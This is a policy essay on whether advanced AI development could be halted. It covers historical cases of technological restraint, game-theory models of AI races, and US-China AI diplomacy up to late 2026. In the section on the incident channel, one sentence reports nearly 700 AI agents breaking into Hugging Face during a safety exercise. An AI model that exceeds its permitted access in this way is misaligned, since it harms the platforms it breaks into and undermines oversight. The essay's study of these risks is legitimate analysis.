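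The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, states promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count 188 member states and note that the treaty has no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are so hard to identify.

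The Soviet Union joined the treaty and violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it began building Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist from it defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992. Former Biopreparat deputy head Ken Alibek published a memoir about it in 1999, a year before Joy held up the American renunciation as a model.

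This case supports the enforcement objection better than any other. The Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons programme for some fifteen years, and an accident and a defector did more to expose it than the treaty did. The case gives less support to the race objection. The United States never restarted its own programme, and the Soviet Union gained no known advantage from its secret lead. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another in fifty years. That may owe more to the weapons than to the treaty, since germs are slow, unpredictable and apt to infect the side that releases them. A worse leak at Sverdlovsk would also have made the outcome look very different. The fact that the Soviet Union never used its weapons offers little reassurance about a technology that is dangerous as soon as it exists, as Yudkowsky feared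 AI would be.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear tests

More cited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that governments cannot contain a technology. The record is better than he suggested. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. When More wrote, in 2000, eight countries had it, and North Korea has since become the ninth. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that states abandoned most of them. This count somewhat overstates restraint, because a state that only considered a bomb gave up very little. Many of those states could also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

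Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries that join without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let international inspectors account for their nuclear material. Iraq was a member but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors did not uncover until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The five powers that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept their arsenals. Limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries is a real achievement of the treaty, but it falls short of relinquishment.

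Nuclear testing offers a closer parallel to an AI moratorium. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, without a signed agreement, while they negotiated a ban. The halt lasted almost three years, although France, which had not joined it, exploded its first bomb in 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. It has lasted, partly because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away. However, both superpowers then conducted hundreds of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout. It did little to slow weapons development, which is probably one reason they kept to it.

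An even earlier effort at restraint in nuclear physics was part of a race. Time's *Doomsday* reports that in 1939 a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. The request covered only publication, and the research itself continued.

### CFCs and human cloning

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to halve production, and later amendments ended almost all of it, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Governments report their countries' production and trade, members restrict trade with non-members, and rich countries help poorer ones pay for the phase-out. Scientists can also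 measure the gases in the air.

People cheated on the CFC limits too. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for about five years. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer could tolerate a breach of that size, as Bostrom had recognised. Manufacturers could also switch to substitutes. DuPont, the largest, backed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements, since its customers wanted refrigeration and did not care which gas provided it.

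Human cloning is unusual among these cases because restraint has held with little formal enforcement. In February 1997 a Scottish laboratory announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed embryos. Within a year, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning a human being, and a group of European countries signed a protocol against it. The United States never passed a national ban, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Even so, no one has publicly proven that they cloned a child. A company called Clonaid claimed to have done so in 2002 but produced no evidence.

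In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives human cloning and the genetic modification of humans as striking examples of restraint. She argues that both would make countries more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them, even without an explicit agreement. The argument is weak for cloning. Governments and companies seem to have little to gain from a clone, people who cannot conceive have other treatments, and a doctor who tried it would risk many failed pregnancies and a scandal. Genetic modification has more to offer, and Grace notes that a researcher in China went to prison for using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies. His sentence may deter others, but it came after the births, and punishment after the fact is no use against a technology where a single breach would be fatal.

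### How representative the cases are

All five cases are famous, and nobody drew them at random. Other researchers have tried to collect more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected large gains from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on other people. AI Impacts is the research group that published Grace's essay. Its list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three cases that it has investigated, with rough estimates of what people gave up:

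- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power, in the countries that rejected it, would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

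If these figures are roughly right, people do forgo technologies of enormous value. But most of that value would have gone to the public. No company would have earned trillions of dollars from a cooler climate, and the ethics boards that hold up challenge trials do not bear the losses from the delay. AI differs because the companies that build it earn money by selling it. AI Impacts lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and the various weapons as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

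Weak demand is the usual explanation for restraint. Grace lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the valuable technologies that people have held back, but concedes that "maybe these just aren't useful". Her better argument is that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody resists a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

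Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because weapons that nobody built are easily forgotten. One of his examples is Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. That is a fair point, but a researcher who looks for restraint will also tend to find it. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. They cannot show how often restraint succeeds without a matching count of dangerous and useful technologies that people did build. Motives are also uncertain. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol engines as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time might explain it just as well.

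### AI on the same variables

The table compares the five cases with advanced AI as it looked in 2005 and as it looks in 2026. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Capable actors | Visibility | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Uncertain | High, but years away | Many laboratories | Low | Safer genes and weakened bacteria |
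| Biological weapons, 1972 | Doubtful for nuclear powers | None | Many states | Low | Other weapons |
| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Very high | None | A few dozen states at most | High for tests, moderate for materials | An ally's protection, for some |
| CFCs, 1987 | Slight | High | A limited number of chemical companies | Moderate, since the gases show up in the air | Other gases, within a few years |
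| Human cloning, 1997 | None | Low | Many laboratories in principle | Low until a birth | Fertility treatment |
| Advanced AI, 2005 | Expected but unproven | Expected but small so far | Nobody yet, in theory any skilled team | Low | Ordinary software |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | High | Very high | A few companies at the frontier, with others behind them | High for large data centres, low for new methods | Existing or narrower AI, in part |

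Of the five, recombinant DNA comes closest to the kind of technology Bostrom thought was probably unstoppable, one that is lucrative and needs no rare materials or large plants. It is also the one that scientists took up again within months. AI as people imagined it in 2005 fits the same description, so his doubt about stopping it was reasonable on the evidence of the time. More's "practically zero" went much further than that evidence allowed. He had no good reason to ignore the ozone treaty, which was by then thirteen years old.

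A limit on AI would be easier to police now than in 2005, because the most capable systems come from a few developers who depend on buildings that are hard to hide. But it would also mean giving up far more, because the systems earn money and armies want them. Maas lists several features that seem to have helped past restraint: a distant, uncertain payoff with no profit along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. In 2022 he considered these weaker or absent for AI. The payoff from AI research did look distant and uncertain in 2005, and a halt would have cost companies very little, but nobody could have said which research to halt.

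None of the five technologies had both great military and great commercial value, so none is a close precedent for AI in 2026. Nuclear weapons are the nearest military comparison, and governments settled for limits on who could own them and how they could be tested. CFCs are the nearest commercial comparison, and their manufacturers stopped opposing restrictions once they had substitutes to sell. AI companies would be in a similar position only if less capable systems could satisfy most of their customers.

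## Formal models: when a technology race is unavoidable and when it is not

According to the race objection, each country or company will carry on with AI because a side that stops alone will lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when that reasoning holds. In the simplest models, two sides each choose between racing and restraint. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

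In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, and to race otherwise. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after a hare, which he can catch alone. An agreement to stop can hold in a stag hunt if each side trusts the other to keep it, but in a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties, because each side would want to break it even if it expected the other to comply.

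Arguments about AI often leave out another game, Deadlock, in which both sides would rather race together than stop together. Max More's position in 2000 comes closest to this, because he thought the benefits of the new technologies were too great to give up. Someone who holds that view does not need the race objection, which matters only to people who would stop if their rivals did.

### A worked example

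Suppose that each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, since neither then gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing by one side or both carries the same probability *p* of a catastrophe, which would lower each side's payoff by 20. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the game changes with *p*. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
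|---|---:|---:|
| Restrain | 3 | −20*p* |
| Race | 5 − 20*p* | 1 − 20*p* |

With no danger, racing scores higher whether the rival holds back (5 to 3) or races (1 to 0), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Danger lowers the score for racing against a rival that holds back to 5 − 20*p*. Mutual restraint is stable if that score is at most 3, which requires *p* to be at least 0.1. Above a 10% risk, neither side would gain by breaking a mutual halt, even in secret and without penalty.

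If the rival races, racing is better by one point however high the risk, because the catastrophe threatens both sides anyway and holding back only lets the rival get ahead. At a 20% risk, each side gets 3 if both hold back and −3 if both race, yet both outcomes are stable.

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If a side thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice when *q* exceeds 1/(20*p* − 1). At a risk of 11%, a side must therefore be more than 83% confident that its rival will hold back, but at a risk of 20% the threshold falls to 33%. Restraint also requires the two sides to agree about the danger. A side that puts the risk at 5% expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, so it races. A rival that foresees this will race as well, even if it puts the risk at 20%, because it then expects −3 from racing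 and −4 from holding back.

Inspection can partly replace a shared belief in the danger. Let *d* be the chance that the rival discovers a breach early enough to race too, in which case the cheat gets 1 instead of 5. Restraint is then stable if 5 − 4*d* − 20*p* is at most 3. With an even chance of discovery, restraint is stable even if nobody sees any danger.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, applies a similar model to superintelligence. In its model, restraint becomes stable at a 10% risk of catastrophe if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. If the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, each extra racer adds danger, and restraint can be the best choice whatever the rival does. In the worked example, if each racer ran a separate 10% risk, joining a race would yield a payoff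 of −2.8 and staying out would yield −2.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

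The table applies their formulas to teams with a maximum skill of 2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), for whom a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Halving enmity cuts the 42% in the table to 23%. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' skill usually increases the danger. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has reason to give up safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing about anyone's skill has less to gain from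 taking risks.

The model supports the fear that competition makes teams less cautious, but it cannot show that stopping is impossible, because it gives no team the option of not building AI. The figures in the table are also based on the assumption that a rival's success is no better than a disaster, which someone who fears extinction would reject.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would help competing companies to be careful. They were then working at OpenAI, one of those companies. Of their five factors, high trust raises *q* in the worked example, and the other four change the payoffs:

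- Large shared gains from cooperation raise the 3.
- A small loss from cooperating alone raises the 0.
- A small gain from exploiting a cautious rival lowers the 5.
- A large shared loss from mutual recklessness lowers the 1.

Askell and colleagues also questioned whether being first is worth much. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case a company far ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. They still assumed at least a moderate advantage for the leader, as a deliberately pessimistic case.

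### Models from 2025 and 2026

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a less gloomy result than its title suggests. The report, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, models two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thought in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner gets *A* and the loser *B*, and if either accelerates, *c* is subtracted from both countries’ payoffs. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is below one half.

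Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected gain by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this increase exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, for example, the increase is 16, so restraint can hold only if the shared cost *c* exceeds 16. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, likewise concluded in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

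Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them succeeds. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat can sustain restraint if success in any one round is unlikely and mutual restraint earns more than mutual acceleration before either country succeeds. The second condition may well fail for AI, because companies can sell each improved system as soon as they have it.

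Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a moratorium on superintelligence directly. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses runs none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, their formulas give two thresholds. If the rival pauses, pausing becomes the best response when a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival races, the threshold is about 8.9 times. Between these values, the states are in a stag hunt, in which each does best by matching the other's choice.

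Roussel and colleagues found that when one state is well ahead, there is a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. This resembles More's warning about partial restraint. The model's "moratorium" is also temporary, since even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. The result therefore supports a halt for the sake of safety, but it is little help in judging whether to give up the technology.

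The most detailed of these models, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), has two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms care only about profit, and no government intervenes. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

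The outcome depends on how the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, compares with two cutoffs: (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

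Below 0.5, permanent pacing is unstable, because either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does. From 0.5 to 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 1, perpetual racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms will pace themselves even when the dangers are much smaller.

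Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that firms can hide new systems until they release them. The longer a firm can cheat before its rival notices, the larger the lead it can build. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Knowledge of rivals therefore helps to sustain pacing in this model, whereas it made the race more dangerous in Armstrong's. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach, so information makes the threat of a response credible.

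### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

People who think real races resemble the prisoner's dilemma argue that the benefits go to the leader, the danger is disputed and cheating is hard to detect. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two of them before disagreeing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that falling a few months behind could leave a country behind permanently, and that any agreement would be too easy to break out of. Hunter Ash, another opponent of a halt, argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the side that held back would have no chance to retaliate.

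*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes the argument about the leader's prize. If the winner takes nearly everything and both sides would suffer in any catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. Each side may rush even when it expects a loss from doing so, because waiting lets the rival take the prize and does not remove the danger. The same logic applies to the right-hand column of the worked example. It holds when a rival will race anyway, but it does not show that two sides able to make a credible agreement would refuse one.

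A larger prize does make agreement harder. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, restraint would require a 30% risk instead of 10%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies that such a large prize also creates dangers. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race for it makes both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that races because it expects others to race may help cause them to do so.

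The dispute over the danger is a more serious problem for the optimists. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can observe how far safety has advanced, which no one can measure today. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a side with much to gain from racing has a motive to believe the lower estimates.

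Even people who know the odds may focus too much on the next move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development earns more points in every round but adds to the risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, which is worse once the final risk exceeds about 13%. Each round on its own is a Deadlock, so only a player who considers the whole race has a reason to develop safely.

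How easily a rival can cheat depends on the kind of work, since a better training method is much easier to hide than a data centre. Even if cheating is easy, a stag hunt can still end in restraint, but only if both sides believe the danger is great enough to make cheating unattractive.

### Which versions of the objection the models support

The models most strongly support the objection in its unilateral form, the form Kurzweil gave it. In the worked example and the one-shot RAND game, racing is the best reply to a close rival that is determined to continue, however great the danger. A side has reason to slow down alone only in some of the other models, when the danger is very high or its lead is comfortable. A best reply is best for the side that chooses it, and may not be best for everyone.

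In these models, a race is unavoidable only if the gain from racing alone exceeds the expected harm, or if neither side can trust or check the other. They therefore do not support the general claim that rivals will always race. They also do not show that Joy's proposal would have worked, because they model a slowdown or a conditional pause, which is much easier to reconcile with self-interest than permanent relinquishment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep advancing as safety improves, and in RAND's, cautious countries still build the technology at a normal pace.

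Yudkowsky's worry about unanimity also remains valid, because trust is harder to maintain among many parties. If each rival independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, a country with one rival can be 95% confident that nobody will defect. With twenty rivals, its confidence falls to 36%.

Joy's critics could have drawn most of these distinctions in 2000. The political scientist Robert Jervis had analysed arms races using both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in a well-known 1978 article. Most of the critics never asked which game described the race they expected. McGinnis came closest in 2010, when he argued that a ban was unworkable partly because states mistrusted each other. In a stag hunt, mistrust is enough to cause a race, but inspections can reduce that mistrust.

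## Government conduct: what the United States and China have done

The race objection depends mostly on the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries. Their governments have competed openly in AI since 2017, and neither has offered to stop or slow its development. They have still agreed on a few points, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of their agreements limits what either country may develop.

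### What each government says it wants to win

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The council called AI a new focus of international competition. It wanted China to match the world's best by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). It also wanted the first laws, ethical rules and methods of safety assessment by 2025. The council openly aimed for China to lead the AI industry, but it did not describe a contest to build one decisive machine.

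American officials took the plan as a challenge. Congress created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and in its 2021 final report the commission urged the country to win the competition with China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Within weeks, the administration restricted chip sales to China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but most people use the term to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

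The Trump administration made winning the AI race official policy. In *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could win that contest by selling more chips and software, without building superintelligence. Three days after the White House plan came out, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan in Shanghai for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for it. In August China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through the economy, with a target of over 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027.

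More recent American statements sound as if the goal had changed, because the administration now calls AI of every kind "super intelligence", or SI. "But whoever wins SI wins," President Trump told reporters in November 2026, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The remark suggests that he expects a single winner, but it does not commit the United States to a race for machines far beyond human ability.

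### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments had begun to discuss the dangers of AI before Trump returned to office. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, both signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Later that month Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Woodside, California, and authorised talks between officials.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan later said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, since a limit that applies equally to both sides preserves the leader's advantage, and Sullivan had said that the United States wanted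 the largest lead it could get.

The talks therefore stalled because the Chinese side distrusted American motives and did not share the American view of the danger. The second reason matters more for the race objection, because in most of the models described above, mutual restraint is stable only if both sides believe that racing is dangerous. The delegations at Geneva had not yet got as far as asking whether they could trust each other to keep an agreement.

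Six months later, at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision, so an AI system could still sort warnings of an attack or recommend a response to a person. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The agreement has no provision for inspections, and it probably required neither side to give up anything it wanted, since no government is known to want a machine to launch its missiles. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" and valued it mainly as a first step.

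Sullivan says that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks and found little interest. He served the previous president, so he is not a neutral witness, but the new administration's conduct fits his account. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the closing statement of an international AI summit in Paris, although China signed it.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an AI model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic, the American company that built it, withheld it from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, noted that Mythos and another recent model had found flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Officials told the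 Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had led the two governments to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing.

Resistance in Washington was still strong. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute there, told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. They saw AI as a winner-take-all race, so they wanted to accelerate its development.

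Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would draw up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". To create a better atmosphere, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested holding separate talks on chip exports, which had dominated the meeting in Geneva.

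The two governments came together in 2026 over the threat that hackers and terrorists posed to both countries, a different danger from the one the Americans had raised in 2024. Governments can guard against that threat by protecting models from theft and repairing weak software, without anyone having to stop building more capable AI. Loss of control over an advanced system is a danger of the development itself, so an agreement to prevent it might require both countries to slow down. Alarm over Mythos made talks possible, but it gave the two sides less reason to discuss a halt than a shared fear of losing control would have.

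### The incident channel

The next summit took place in Washington in late September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials from the two countries had already discussed AI during trade consultations. At the White House three days later, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

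The two governments then announced two measures in almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese State Council called it the China-US AI Dialogue. Despite the American name, the announcement contains nothing specific to superintelligence.

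Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) breaking into websites in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

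Bessent described slightly wider ambitions in a speech that month. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This comes closer to addressing development than anything else in the talks. If both governments used the same tests, they could later agree to block the release of models that fail them, but so far they have only planned to compare methods.

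People often compare the channel to the 1963 nuclear hotline, which gives some grounds for hope. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline that June and signed the test-ban treaty in August, though the hotline did not produce the treaty, which they had been negotiating since 1958. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, is less hopeful and said that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

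### Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said that the technology had harmful elements. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on AI, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on.

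Trump was less hostile to rules when he spoke to reporters after the summit. Frudd quotes him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he could accept reasonable ones unless they were going to "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also announced some "joint guardrails". He may therefore have been objecting in Shenzhen to international rules more than to rules in general, but his condition about trillions of dollars of value would rule out a halt.

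Bessent made the most concrete claim. On 20 November he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024, but the evidence for it is poor. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote only of keeping AI under human control and did not mention limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

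Military planning in both countries seems to be moving in the other direction. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. Neither ambition strictly breaks a rule that a person must be involved, but a person with only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may have little real control over it.

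Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. By this argument, greater danger calls for more speed. In the worked example above, danger favours restraint because both sides bear the same risk however they race. Bessent instead assumes that the danger comes from the rival's AI and that staying ahead protects against it. That may be right for cyberattacks, where better AI can find and repair weaknesses first, but it is a poor guide to the risk that a developer loses control of its own system.

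The two leaders had one more meeting planned for 2026. On 2 December Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported that they were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trade was likely to take up much of their time, because a truce over tariffs and rare minerals was due to expire on 10 January.

### Two readings of China

Both countries want to lead in AI, so in that sense there is a race. It is much less certain whether the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and specialists disagree.

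Some see China as a follower that cares more about using AI than about winning a race to AGI. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe in "multiple races" and have focused on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Sullivan agrees that China's leaders are less preoccupied with AGI than Americans are. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, points to the difference in money. OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion at the time, about forty times as much as leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies. The "AI Plus" policy also fits this reading, because its targets are for adoption. So do China's rules on generative AI, which since 2023 have required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer certain chatbots to the public. A government that wanted superintelligence above all else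 would probably spend more on it and regulate its companies less.

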